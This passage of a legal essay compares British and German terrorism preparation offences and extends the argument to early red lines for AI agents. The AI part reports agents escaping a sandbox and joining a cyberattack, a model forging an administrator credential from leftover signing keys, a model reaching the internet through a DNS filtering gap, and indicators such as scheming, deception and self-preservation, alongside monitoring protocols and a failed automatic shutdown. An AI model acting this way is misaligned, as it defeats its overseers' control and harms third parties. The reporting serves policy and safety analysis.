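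K also challenged the offence's proportionality on appeal. The court gave the legislature wide discretion over whether a new crime was needed, and would have intervened only if parliament had obviously gone too far. It considered a maximum of ten years reasonable for preparing attacks that might kill hundreds of people, especially since judges could go as low as three months in less serious cases. The court also noted that Germany already punished some conduct before any attempt, such as preparing a war of aggression. Some scholars found this reasoning superficial, because nobody had shown that criminal law was the best way to prevent terrorism.

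The hardest objection to answer was that section 89a punished thoughts. The court replied that nobody could be guilty without doing one of the acts it lists. But the list includes a lot of harmless behaviour, which only the offender's state of mind makes wrong. Critics gave the example of someone who buys a large number of flowers whose sap could be made into poison.

German criminal law usually treats a person as acting intentionally if he sees that a result is possible and accepts it. By that test, a man who builds a bomb without having decided whether to use it could be guilty, because he knows that he may end up killing people and accepts it. The court considered this test too weak for an offence that covers such broad conduct and carries such a high sentence. It held that the offender must already be firmly resolved to commit the violent act when he prepares for it. With that restriction,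 it found the section constitutional.

Firm resolve does not require a finished plan. K had not chosen a time, a place or particular victims, and the court did not require him to. But the planned act had to be definite enough for a judge to tell whether it would endanger a state. K's plan was definite enough because he had chosen the weapon, the method and the kind of victim, random people who represented the West. The court reasoned that such an attack could make the public doubt the authorities' ability to protect them, and so threaten Germany's internal security. This reasoning is in tension with the court's statement that merely disturbing the public's sense of security is not enough. Even so, the German test is stricter than section 5, which also covers an intention to commit terrorism in general.

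K nevertheless won this part of his appeal because the Frankfurt judges had not given sufficient grounds for concluding that he was firmly determined to carry out the attack. The Federal Court of Justice quashed the conviction for preparation and sent the case back for retrial, without finding that he lacked the resolve. K had rented a room, bought the parts, tested the mixture and given the police a long statement, but a trial court still had to explain why this evidence proved that he had decided to kill.

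Ohnesorge and colleagues would have preferred the court to narrow the conduct the offence covers instead. They report two criticisms from German scholars. The first is that judges usually have to infer a person's resolve from the same ambiguous conduct that made the extra test necessary. The second is that a defendant can say he had not made up his mind when the evidence against him is thin. This seems less serious than it sounds, because the test exists so that courts acquit people who may really have been undecided, and a court need not believe a defendant if the evidence shows otherwise.

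The section was so broad that one of the court's judges believed his own interests were enough to commit the offence. He said he was interested in chemistry, physics, Islam and the theological statements of a former al-Qaeda member. He withdrew from K's case because he thought this biased him in favour of reading the section narrowly, and he was the first judge of the court to withdraw from a case on his own initiative.

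The statute now includes the firm-resolve requirement but calls it *Absicht*, the ordinary legal term for the strongest form of intention. The government's bill had used the court's phrase. The legal affairs committee replaced it because it considered the two terms equivalent and did not want to suggest that firm resolve was a separate mental state.

The threshold is lower for people who prepare an attack for someone else to carry out. They need only know that their act is meant to make an effective contribution, even if they do not want the attack to happen. The German government took this rule from a 2023 decision of the Federal Court of Justice. Its reasoning was that someone who hands over a weapon usually has no further control over what the other person does with it, so the danger exists once the weapon is handed over, whereas someone preparing his own attack can still change his mind.

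### An attempt to prepare to prepare

In 2014 the UN Security Council told states to prosecute people who go abroad to commit terrorist acts or to train for them. The next year the Bundestag added subsection 2a, which made it a crime to leave Germany, or try to, in order to commit a serious violent offence or to give or receive the kind of training on the list. The destination had to be a country where such training was available.

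An early case under the provision involved a man from Munich who believed in armed jihad. He wanted to learn to use firearms and explosives in Syria and then fight there, probably with Jabhat al-Nusra. On 24 June 2015 he flew to Ankara, but the Turkish authorities would not let him cross the Syrian border, and he was back in Munich two days later. He set out again on 10 October, and police arrested him at Munich Airport after he had passed through security and passport control. He had a one-way ticket, two mobile phones, €270 in cash and new outdoor clothing worth several hundred euros, some of it similar to what soldiers wear in the desert.

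The Regional Court in Munich convicted him of two offences, one for each journey, and imposed a combined sentence of two and a half years. On 6 April 2017, in case 3 StR 326/16, the Federal Court of Justice upheld the judgment and ruled that subsection 2a was constitutional. He never left Germany in October, but the subsection treated trying to leave as equivalent to leaving. The trial court had therefore set the same term, one year and ten months, for each journey.

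Puschke (2018), in *Das neue Terrorismusstrafrecht im Lichte der Verfassung*, called the subsection probably the legislature's gravest aberration so far. He described it as punishing an "attempt to prepare to prepare", a phrase for which he cited the 2017 judgment. In the case of the October journey, the harm to be prevented was an act of violence in Syria. Training would have been preparation for that violence, and flying out would have been preparation for the training. When the police stopped the man, he was still only attempting to fly out. Before he could hurt anyone, he would have had to board the plane, cross a border he had already failed to cross once, find a group and complete its training, and he could have turned back at any of those points.

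The objection is strong on danger but weaker on purpose, at least in this case. A one-way ticket and new boots prove very little, but the man had tried to reach Syria in June, failed, and set off again within four months. A court would have much less evidence of purpose against someone arrested on a first journey. Training also does not have to happen abroad. In another case that Zaunseder and Heblik describe, members of Islamic State used chat messages to instruct a man in making explosives for a bomb attack he planned in Cologne.

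The 2026 reform moved travel into the main list and dropped the condition about the destination. Trying to leave is now an ordinary attempt, for which a court may impose a more lenient sentence than for the completed offence. But the revised subsection 2a also makes it a crime to attempt most of the other acts on the list. The federal government gave the example of trying to buy a weapon. The subsection excludes only attempts to obtain or keep essential materials. Those materials were already a step removed from the weapon, and critics had described obtaining or keeping them, too, as preparing to prepare.

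### Giving up the plan

Under subsection 7, the court may reduce the sentence as far as it sees fit, or impose no punishment under section 89a, if the offender voluntarily gives up the preparation. If he has caused a danger that others will carry on with the plan, and is aware of it, he must also avert or substantially reduce that danger. If the danger passes without his help, a voluntary and serious effort to avert it is enough. The 2026 reform changed only the name of the offence in this subsection.

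This gives a person who has bought the materials a reason to stop, but no guarantee of leniency. German law is more generous to people who abandon an attempt. Under section 24 of the Code, a court cannot punish someone for attempting a crime if they voluntarily stop before completing it. A man who lowers his gun at the last moment therefore escapes punishment for attempted murder, while one who throws away his bomb parts months earlier depends on the judge's discretion. Since attempts to leave Germany are now ordinary attempts, section 24 should also protect a would-be fighter who voluntarily turns back at the airport.

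British law has no such provision for section 5, only the reduction in the sentencing guideline. If Marsh threw his knife into a river in March and abandoned his plan for good, a German court could decide not to punish him, while a British court would start from the sentence for very limited preparations and reduce it.

### The two offences compared

The table shows section 89a as it has stood since April 2026.

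| | Section 5, Terrorism Act 2006 | Section 89a, German Criminal Code |
|---|---|---|
| **Conduct** | Any conduct in preparation | Five listed kinds: instruction, weapons and dangerous tools, essential materials, leaving Germany, entering Germany. Attempts count for all except essential materials |
| **Purpose** | Intention to commit terrorism or to help someone else commit it, including the aim of advancing a cause | Intention to commit a terrorist offence; for helpers, knowledge is enough. Travellers must have one of the listed aims. No cause required |
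| **Specificity of the plan** | An intention to commit terrorism in general is enough | Time, place and victims can remain open, but the act must be definite enough to judge the threat to a state |
| **Penalty** | Up to life imprisonment | Six months to ten years; from three months in less serious cases |
| **Withdrawal** | No defence; the guideline allows a lower sentence | The court may reduce the punishment or waive it |

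## The case for acting at the preparation stage

Both offences would let the police arrest Marsh by the time he buys the knife in March, a month before he goes near the minister. The main reason to allow this is that an attempt leaves the police so little time to act. Under English law, he is clearly attempting murder only once he runs at her, which takes a few seconds. The police could stop him a little sooner for carrying a knife in public, a much less serious crime, but only if they had some reason to search him. Otherwise, they would need an officer within arm's length of the minister to stop him.

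Plots that need more preparation give the police more time to intervene. K, the student in the German case, rented a room, bought materials and tested a mixture over several weeks, and each step gave the police a chance to catch him. An attacker with a kitchen knife or a van can skip nearly all of this, which is why Germany added dangerous tools to the list of items its preparation offence covers. Ziamani already had his weapons in his rucksack when police stopped him in the street, and his trial judge thought he was hours away from killing someone.

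If the police instead waited until the last moment to step in, they would have to watch the suspect constantly, and one lapse could be enough for him to get away. German police were watching K after his explosion, but he still flew to Pakistan. Waiting also puts other people at risk. The passengers on Marsh's train in April would be sitting next to a man with a knife so that prosecutors could have a stronger case against him.

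Legislators in both countries had this problem in mind, and during the 2026 reform the German Christian Democrats stated the general principle that the more dangerous the planned act, the earlier the law may step in. Suppose that one in ten of the people who get as far as Marsh has in March would go through with it. If each plans a station bombing that would kill 50 people, leaving ten of them alone would lead to 50 deaths on average. If each plans to steal a coat, a shop would lose one coat on average. Many people would accept ten arrests to prevent the bombing, but hardly anyone would accept them to save the coat. Nobody knows the real proportion, though, and the argument is much weaker if it is one in a thousand.

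Wrongly leaving a bomber alone is also a worse mistake than wrongly convicting someone of preparation. A court can later free the convicted person, though it cannot give him back the years he spent in prison, but nobody can do anything for the people the bomber kills.

Jonathan Hall, the Independent Reviewer, extended the argument beyond terrorism after the Southport murders, when he recommended an offence that would cover someone who plans a massacre without a political cause. If the reason for acting early is the number of people who may die, the planner's ideology seems irrelevant.

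Marsh is dangerous, but he has also decided to kill someone and started to act on it, and some criminal lawyers think he deserves punishment for that alone. Suppose a car hits him on his way to the station in April and he spends the month in hospital. The minister is safe only by luck, and Marsh is no better a person than if he had caught the train. On this view, known as subjectivism, guilt should depend on what people choose to do, whatever happens afterwards. The law of conspiracy already works this way, since the agreement alone is enough for guilt. Section 5 requires more than conspiracy does, because a lone planner has to do something as well as decide.

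The moral argument is weaker in February than in April, when the car prevented an attack that Marsh was on his way to commit. In February, a man with a notebook may still change his mind, and German law allows for this by letting a court waive the punishment if he does.

### Early lines for AI agents

People who propose early red lines for AI rely on the argument about time and do not need to claim that a program deserves punishment. The World Economic Forum group that includes Stuart Russell complains that developers often build a system first and then try to reduce its harmful tendencies, an approach that may not be enough once systems act more autonomously. The group wants developers to give strong guarantees in advance that a system will stay within its limits, as the nuclear and aviation industries do. As a backstop, it suggests real-time monitoring that automatically shuts a system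 down when it detects a violation.

The group lists self-replication as a red line because it undermines human control and can amplify harm, particularly if the system evades shutdown. The German government reasoned similarly about people who hand over a weapon for someone else's attack. In both cases the early step matters because it removes later chances to intervene. The group stresses, however, that it is not urging regulators to adopt every red line on its list.

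Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, ask when an AI incident should go to international authorities before it has hurt anyone. They argue that three conditions together justify this: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the risk and the harm it leads to. Marsh's plot could meet the first two conditions. The third has more to do with how companies run AI systems. A developer may see its model helping a stranger make a biological weapon, but will probably not see what the stranger does next. They cite smallpox as a precedent, because World Health Organization rules require countries to report even a single case.

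According to Gomez and colleagues, the triggers in current AI laws mostly depend on confirmed harm. Under SB 53, California's law on the most advanced models, the unauthorised copying of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death, injury or property damage. They found one exception in that law, which covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls. These laws govern reporting, so a developer can still halt a system sooner. But the authorities may not hear about stolen weights until someone has used them to cause harm.

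The paper's own framework is still fairly restrained. In a trial on ten incidents, it discarded an alleged terrorist plot involving the poison ricin and produced only an alert, the middle of its three outcomes, for an autonomous agent that had pursued misaligned goals.

The Institute for Security and Technology, in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, takes its method from intelligence agencies, which track signs that an attack may be coming. It defines loss of control as a state in which an AI system has departed so far from its authorised limits that its operators can no longer prevent, contain or reverse the results. It proposes watching for seven indicators:

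- **Scheming:** covertly pursuing misaligned goals while appearing to be aligned.
- **Manipulation:** finding and exploiting vulnerable people, including the system's own operators.
- **Deception:** systematically giving people false beliefs, by misstatement or omission.
- **Self-preservation:** acting to avoid shutdown, correction or replacement.
- **Unauthorised resource acquisition:** obtaining restricted access, higher permissions, human help or data beyond what the system may have.
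- **Goal misgeneralisation:** competently pursuing an unintended goal that happened to succeed in training.
- **Drift:** gradually losing alignment as developers deploy and update the system.

Unauthorised resource acquisition is the nearest equivalent to Marsh buying his knife. Goal misgeneralisation and drift are system faults more than acts, and have no real counterpart in the law of preparation. The institute reports that all seven have already appeared in experiments, research or deployed systems. It expects loss of control to develop gradually, which would leave time to act on the signs. It also argues that even a 5% chance of the worst case should make the problem a security priority. This argument applies the Christian Democrats' principle to a much larger harm.

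AI agents may leave even less time to intervene than a man with a knife, and there can be far more of them. In July 2026 thousands of OpenAI's agents got out of their sandbox, the sealed-off environment used to test them. Hundreds of them took part in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, another AI company, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. A developer can start hundreds of copies of a model at once, whereas a terrorist has to recruit accomplices one by one, and any of them might go to the police.

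Copies of the same model, given similar tasks, are also likely to find similar ways round a restriction, so one copy's early misconduct is evidence about the rest. Marsh's notebook, by contrast, is not evidence about other people. One agent can also build on another's work. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes an OpenAI model that found signing-key material left over from earlier agents' activity and used it to create a new administrator credential.

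If OpenAI had warning signs weeks before the attack, as Axios reported, those signs could have triggered an early red line. But hindsight makes this argument look stronger than it is, because the press rarely reports similar signs that came to nothing.

### How far each line is from harm

Researchers and developers have now drawn or proposed lines at almost every distance from harm. The furthest is in Seulki Lee's working paper *PRISM Risk Signal Framework* (2026), which looks at how a model ranks values before it has done anything. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets capability thresholds. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) added a line based on conduct. The table starts with the furthest line.

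| What the line looks at | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Value orderings | Lee: for example, "power" enters a model's top five values out of ten, or "security" wins at least 95% of its choices | Monitoring, and closer testing where the results warrant it |
| Capability | OpenAI: a model reaches a "High" or "Critical" threshold | High: no deployment until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. Critical: safeguards during development too |
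| Tendencies shown in tests | Institute for Security and Technology, level 1: indicators appear only in research or controlled evaluations | Proportionate safeguards; the institute leaves concrete measures to later publications |
| Early conduct | OpenAI: monitoring flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary | Staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false |
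| Attempted harm, or the last step before it | World Economic Forum: an agent breaks into a computer system | Automatic shutdown when monitors detect the violation |
| | Gomez and colleagues: a model helps with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, its weights leak, or its developer loses control | Immediate escalation to international level, with or without confirmed harm |

The responses mostly get firmer as harm gets closer. For example, a model with odd values gets more tests, while an agent that breaks into a computer gets shut down. Under Section 5, the response also depends on how close the harm is, but only through the length of the prison sentence.

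The PRISM test makes a model choose between options that favour different values, in about 18,900 scenarios across fields such as medicine, law and defence. A value's win rate is the share of its contests that it wins. Similar tests cover which kinds of evidence and which sources the model trusts. Lee defines 27 warning signals in all. A signal becomes a "confirmed risk" if an item's position and its gap from other items are both abnormal, and a "watch signal" if only one is.

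Lee ran the tests on seven models and collected about 397,000 answers. All seven ranked power ninth or tenth, so none came near that line. One small model, gpt-5-nano, chose security 96.6% of the time and set off eight signals. This approach is attractive because one ranking might predict behaviour in thousands of situations that nobody has thought to test. But Lee acknowledges that the link between a model's rankings and its behaviour when it answers freely still needs validation, and the thresholds come from the same seven models. For now, a signal shows that a model is unusual, not whether it is dangerous. In Marsh's case, the equivalent would be questioning him about his values before January, when he had not yet thought of killing anyone.

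Capability thresholds have had more practical effect. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that its model Astra might have reached the critical capability threshold in cybersecurity, and it began requiring monitoring whenever the model used tools. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to meet the threshold. Given suitable tools and access, Astra could find new security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human direction. The finding required no evidence that Astra had attacked anyone or was inclined to.

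The conduct line is the one most like a preparation offence. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a small unit of text) it produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. These look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. If they find a likely violation of a critical boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who have half an hour to rule out a false alarm. Under OpenAI's rule, the teams should pause the activity if they are still unsure, whereas a criminal court must acquit if it is in doubt. Acting despite doubt is much easier to defend when a mistake would delay a training run rather than send someone to prison.

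### The September 2026 pause

A month after OpenAI announced this rule, an incident with one of its research models tested it. On 20 September the model was practising a search task and should have had no access to the live internet. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) explains that the system was meant to send web requests to an offline copy of the web. But the model could still reach a DNS resolver, a service that translates web addresses into the numbers computers use, and OpenAI had left a gap in the filtering. The model used the gap to send queries to a public chatbot while trying to answer a research question.

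OpenAI detected this quickly but was slow to stop it. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. If the alert had the highest priority, the run continued about two hours longer than the August rule allowed.

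OpenAI then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as any use of them with tools. It explained, in words quoted by IANS, that its safety case (a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe) had assumed "that the model could not access the live internet". That assumption was now false, and other models might have been able to use the same gap. OpenAI said the pause would last until it had confirmed the fix and done more red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October.

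OpenAI intervened early in one sense, because it stopped work over a breach of containment without waiting for another attack like the one in July. But Kahn noted that this was the company's second pause in less than three months, and that the security improvements made after the first had evidently not been enough. The research firm Transluce also said it had evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions about this.

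OpenAI lost eleven days of work on its best models because of the pause. It also abandoned the affected model's training and planned to start a fresh run with better alignment. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company later described the pause as a competitive disadvantage, since a developer that holds back alone can lose ground to its rivals. In August OpenAI estimated that ongoing monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covered. Most of these burdens fell on OpenAI, which had chosen to accept them.

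OpenAI changed its rules during and after the pause. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by earning rewards for completing tasks. In October the company announced that its frontier models would no longer have any internet access during training (Campbell 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). By November it was also using its strongest models to test the containment continually, and it required one review before a model moved from research to staff use and another before release.

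It also fixed the part that had failed in September. Under the August rule, staff had half an hour to decide whether an alert was real. Now the system automatically stops a training job if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Once someone orders a halt, a research job's output should stop within 35 seconds. The new trigger depends only on whether the model reached the internet, so nobody has to work out what it was trying to do before the job stops.

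## The pre-crime critique and the limits its authors propose

Critics of preparation offences object that the state punishes people for crimes nobody has committed. They often call this pre-crime, a word from Philip K. Dick's story *The Minority Report* (1956), in which three mutants foresee murders and the police lock up the future murderers before they can act. The prisoners protest that they are innocent, and the head of the programme admits that in a sense they are.

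The Oxford criminal lawyer Lucia Zedner helped bring the word "pre-crime" into criminology with her 2007 article "Pre-crime and post-criminology?". McCulloch and Pickering (2009), in *Pre-Crime and Counter-Terrorism*, quote her account of a society where forestalling risks "competes with and even takes precedence over responding to wrongs done". They apply the idea to the laws that followed the attacks of September 2001. They argue that terrorism suits this way of thinking because people use the label before any court has reached a verdict. *Future threat* likens such laws to the military strategy of striking at threats before they emerged, which George W. Bush set out before the invasion of Iraq. Jude McCulloch and Dean Wilson later wrote a book on the subject, *Pre-crime*. Florence Lee cites the book in her Oxford thesis on terrorism offences that apply even earlier than preparation, for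 the view that legislators create such offences to disrupt and incapacitate "would-be" criminals.

The critique combines several complaints, and some of them damage section 5 and section 89a much more than others.

### Punishing a prediction

By March, Marsh has bought a kitchen knife, which is lawful and hurts nobody. If a court sends him to prison for it, his crime is serious only because of a killing in April that never took place. Andrew Ashworth and Lucia Zedner object to this in *Preventive Justice* (2014). In a passage quoted in Edwards's *Counter-terrorism and counter-law* (2018), they write that it is wrong in principle "to hold a person liable now for her possible future actions". Edwards adds the practical difficulty that, once the police have stepped in, there may be no way to tell a plot that would have ended in murder from one that would have come to nothing, except by accepting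 the prosecution's account.

Defenders of the offences can answer that a conviction requires no forecast. The jury in a section 5 case could be fairly sure that Marsh would have lost his nerve and still convict him, provided that he meant to kill the minister when he bought the knife. His crime is what he had already decided and begun to do. But this answer depends on the premise that intending a future wrong is itself a wrong, which the legal theorists Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan, also quoted by Edwards, state openly. Anyone who rejects that premise will think that Marsh is going to prison for his thoughts and that the knife is only a pretext.

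The answer also justifies the conviction better than it justifies the sentence. Under the British sentencing guideline, the judge considers how likely the attack was to kill several people. An offender can therefore receive a life sentence partly because of a judge's estimate of harm that did not happen.

Another defence, from the American scholar Claire Finkelstein, is that exposing people to a risk already harms them, whatever happens next. Lee finds this helpful. She thinks the traditional rule that the state may use force only to prevent harm to others would limit these offences better if it counted substantial risks as harms and ignored trivial ones. But she also reports the philosopher Victor Tadros's objection that nobody can quantify the risk from terrorism. Marsh's case raises a further problem. The minister is in more danger in February than she was at Christmas, but almost all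 of the extra danger comes from his decision rather than his notebook. If risk justifies punishment, it would justify punishing Marsh for the decision alone.

The criminal lawyer Gabriel Hallevy comes close to accepting that conclusion. He proposes treating any act that follows a decision to commit a crime as an attempt, because the person "became a danger to society when he made his decision". Edwards calls this draconian and thinks section 5 follows much the same logic. The comparison is fair on conduct, because a notebook would be enough under both rules. Section 5 is narrower mainly because it applies only to terrorism.

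### The chance to change one's mind

In February, Marsh still has to decide to buy a knife, board the train, enter the building and attack, and he could stop at any of these points. The legal scholar Peter Ramsay, whom Edwards cites, argues that preparation offences give offenders no time to reconsider and so fail to treat them as people who can reason about what they do. In Ramsay's words, the underlying assumption is that "[i]t is not the act but the actor that is dangerous". Lee regards the freedom to change one's mind as a fundamental right in liberal theories of autonomy.

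However, Marsh had a chance to reconsider before his first step, and the state does not obviously owe him another before every later one. Giving him more time to reflect would put the minister at risk. Conspirators lose their chance to reconsider as soon as they agree on a crime, and few people consider this a scandal. Arresting Marsh in March would also take away his opportunity to stop, even if no court ever convicted him. Fairness arguably requires only that the court not assume he would have gone ahead.

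The objection is much harder to answer when the law gives people no credit for stopping. If Marsh has second thoughts in March, he is still guilty under section 5, so he would take a large risk by telling a doctor or a friend why he needed help. This is unfair to him, and it may also make the attack more likely. The German provision on voluntary withdrawal largely avoids the problem.

In a 2004 article, the German criminal law theorist Günther Jakobs distinguished criminal law for citizens from *Feindstrafrecht*, criminal law for enemies. When a citizen commits a crime, the state still expects him to follow the rules in future, and it punishes him to reaffirm the rule he broke. An enemy gives no assurance that he will follow the rules at all, so the state treats him as a source of danger. It steps in long before he does any harm, barely reduces the penalty to account for this, and cuts back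 his procedural rights.

Jakobs first used the term in 1985, mainly to criticise how German law was expanding. By 2004 he was arguing that a state sometimes needs such rules, and that it should keep them separate so that they do not spread into the law for everyone else. Many German scholars were appalled, because their constitution protects the dignity of every person, including terrorists. The proposal is also circular, because somebody has to decide who the enemies are, and the usual way to find out whether a person is a terrorist is to hold a trial with full procedural rights.

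Neither preparation offence fits Jakobs's description completely. Section 89a has a maximum sentence of ten years, well below the penalty for murder, and its withdrawal provision makes sense only if the offender can still be reasoned with. Section 5 is closer, since it has a maximum sentence of life and no withdrawal provision. But British defendants are tried in the ordinary courts, and the prosecution must prove its case beyond reasonable doubt. The main departure from normal procedure that Edwards mentions is secrecy, as in a 2014 trial on preparation and possession charges that was held partly behind closed doors.

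### Interrupting suspects instead of guiding citizens

Edwards's own argument is about the purpose of these offences. He takes the term "counter-law" from the criminologist Richard Ericson, who used it for laws that weaken the traditional principles and procedures of criminal law to head off threats. Edwards describes what such laws weaken through four demands, adapted from a list by the legal philosopher Lon Fuller. Laws should apply equally to everyone. People should be able to find out what the laws require, to comply and still have room to live as they choose, and to ask for the reasons behind a law and challenge it with some hope of success.

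Few legal systems satisfy all of this, and the philosopher Matthew Kramer argues that a system above a certain threshold has the rule of law even if it could do better. Edwards prefers Nigel Simmonds's view that the rule of law is an ideal that a country can move towards or away from. On that view, a few bad statutes matter even if the courts otherwise work well. Prosecutors also use terrorism offences often in terrorism cases. Edwards counted 391 charges in the 155 successful prosecutions that the CPS listed between the passing of the 2006 Act and the end of 2016. About two-thirds were for terrorism offences, and he classes every one of these as inchoate, preparatory or based on a state of affairs such as possession.

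Edwards thinks Parliament wrote these offences so that the police could interrupt behaviour that experts find worrying, and that the offences give people little guidance on how to behave. An officer who investigated one group convicted of preparation said the inquiry had not found "any blueprint, attack plan or endgame". Edwards also compares two men who made bombs. Ryan McGee, a soldier and a vocal racist, built one that worked. Prosecutors accepted that he never meant to use it for terrorism or violence and charged him with explosives and information offences. He received two years. The other man, Tabbakh, built a crude device that could not have worked. He too denied any terrorist purpose, but he was convicted of preparation and received seven years.

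The contrast proves less than it seems to, because Section 5 depends on purpose. Two men who build similar bombs ought to be treated differently if only one of them plans to kill people. Edwards accepts that prosecutors may have had different evidence, but argues that outsiders cannot check. The label "terrorist" may also come first and make an innocent explanation harder to believe.

One reply Edwards considers is that the guidance is clear, because anyone preparing an act of terrorism should stop. He answers that this confuses what a person intends with what the authorities infer from his behaviour. He is right that an innocent person cannot always tell which of his purchases will later look sinister, but that problem of evidence arises with any crime that depends on intention. Under section 5 the innocent person has not broken the law, however suspicious he looks. The collector with an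 army manual is in a worse position under section 58, because he has to guess whether a jury will find his excuse reasonable.

Others reply that prosecutors can be trusted not to bring silly cases. Scholars have pointed out that eating healthily or putting on clean clothes could count as preparation if a terrorist did it for that purpose, yet nobody expects either to be prosecuted. Edwards is not reassured, because the public sees the cases that succeed but has no full record of those that failed or were dropped, and so cannot judge how well prosecutors choose. He also quotes the American scholar William Stuntz, who warned that prosecutors' discretion makes broad laws tolerable and so encourages legislators to write more of them.

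This is the strongest part of the counter-law argument, but German law shows that the problem is partly avoidable. It lists the acts that count as preparation instead of covering "any conduct", so people can better tell what is prohibited. A German who takes notes on a politician's engagements can know that he is not committing the preparation offence, whatever the police think of his opinions.

### Who comes under suspicion

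Broad offences worry some communities more than others. Edwards argues that most people can be confident that nobody will ever treat their shopping as preparation for an attack. Members of some communities cannot, and they may avoid lawful meetings, books or remarks for fear of how these would look later. He quotes Tadros's complaint that such laws treat people "as objects of control rather than as citizens to be engaged with". Lee argues that laws that reach too far can also alienate minority communities and so feed the radicalisation the laws are meant to prevent.

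A defender could say, with some justification, that section 5 applies to everyone in the same words, and that biased policing is a reason to reform the police. A burglary law does not become unjust because officers search too many young men. But section 5 leaves more room for prejudice than a burglary law does. A burglar has to enter a building, which limits how far an officer's prejudices can mislead him. Under section 5, any conduct can count and the case depends on purpose, so there are fewer facts to correct a mistaken first impression. Edwards also thinks it is unacceptable to sacrifice a minority's rights for the majority's security, even if doing so makes the majority safer.

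It is hard to say how much of this harm section 5 itself causes, because the fear Edwards describes could equally come from bans on organisations or from the offences of possessing information. He thinks the bans are especially questionable, because banning a group with roots in one community puts that community's members at greater risk of incriminating themselves.

### Speech and research

The clearest threat to free speech comes from two other offences in the Terrorism Act 2006. Section 1 makes it a crime to publish a statement that encourages terrorism, including one that glorifies it in a way that invites imitation. Section 2 covers distributing such material. Recklessness is enough for either offence, and the prosecution does not have to show that anybody was encouraged. In Edwards's example, C circulates material praising terrorist acts. B reads it and encourages A, who then makes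 a threat. C may be guilty even though nobody has been hurt and he never met A. Edwards says the only safe course for someone circulating such material is to attach a clear disclaimer.

Researchers have more to fear from section 58, which covers possessing information useful to terrorists. Since 2019, viewing such material online once has been enough to commit the offence, and the maximum sentence is now 15 years. Academic study should count as a reasonable excuse, but a cautious institution may not want to rely on a defence it would have to raise in court. Lee cites the British Library's decision in 2015 not to take an archive of Taliban documents because of fears about terrorism law.

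Lee suggests narrowing the speech offences along the lines of American law. The prosecution would have to prove that the speaker meant to produce imminent unlawful action and was likely to succeed. Supporters of the present law could reply that propaganda works slowly, so an imminence test would miss most of it. Lee accepts that online material can take a long time to have any effect. But she also finds only weak evidence that such material radicalises people, which makes it harder to justify punishing those who merely pass it on.

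Section 5 is less open to this objection because it requires an intention to commit terrorism, which neither a historian of the Taliban nor a man with violent opinions and no plans has. Speech still matters, but as evidence. Prosecutors used Ziamani's Facebook posts to help show what he meant to do with his hammer and knife. They could hardly do otherwise, since people often reveal their purposes by talking about them. As a result, someone with extreme but lawful opinions runs a greater risk when he buys a crossbow than a neighbour who keeps his opinions to himself. The German judge evidently saw this difficulty when he withdrew from the pipe-bomb case because of his own interest in chemistry and Islam.

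### Preparation as a crime within limits

Few of these critics want to abolish preparation offences altogether. Ashworth and Zedner accept that preventing harm is a proper aim of criminal law. According to Lee, they think the case for criminalising conduct weakens as the conduct gets further from the harm and as the harm gets less serious. They also want legislators to use criminal law only when milder measures would fail. In 2010 the Law Commission reasoned from a similar principle that the more remote the conduct is from the harm, the stronger the argument for requiring intention or knowledge, or at least recklessness.

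In a passage that Edwards quotes, Antony Duff, a philosopher of criminal law, says that the definition of a crime should specify a public wrong that justifies calling someone to account in a criminal court. Nobody should have to answer an accusation of buying a knife, but an accusation of buying one to kill the minister plainly calls for an answer. On this approach, a preparation offence is acceptable if its definition includes the accused's purpose and the prosecution has to prove it. If the definition leaves the purpose out, it has to specify some other public wrong.

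Andrew Simester and Andrew von Hirsch, who have written together on the limits of criminal law, are especially concerned with harm that will occur only if somebody makes a further choice. Suppose a shop assistant sells Marsh his knife, and a friend who knows what it is for lends him the money. Both have contributed to the attack, but the assistant is not responsible for it, because what a customer does with a knife is the customer's affair. The friend, however, has made the plan partly his own, which Simester and von Hirsch call "normative involvement". They think it is unfair to blame one person for another's later choice without such involvement.

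Simester divides the problem of remoteness into three questions: whether the conduct has a real connection to the harm, how far apart they are, and whether it is fair to hold the person responsible for what would have followed. An intention to cause the harm usually supplies the connection, and Lee argues that an innocent-looking act such as possession should be a crime only if the person has that intention. Distance is much harder to judge. Scholars have argued for decades about where an attempt should begin, but Lee notes that few have asked how far before that point the law may reach.

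Von Hirsch also offers a procedure for deciding whether a risk justifies a new crime. Legislators should first weigh the gravity and likelihood of the harm against the value of the conduct and how far a ban would restrict people's choices. They should then check that the ban does not violate rights such as privacy or free expression. This explains why a general ban on buying kitchen knives would be absurd even though some buyers are murderers, while a ban on buying one to commit murder would deprive the public of nothing valuable.

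### Nine constraints and their weight

Lee collects these and other ideas into nine constraints. She developed them for offences that come even earlier than section 5, but they can also be applied to preparation.

| Constraint | What it requires | How strong Lee thinks it is |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | The conduct causes harm to others or a risk of it | Much stronger if substantial risk counts as harm |
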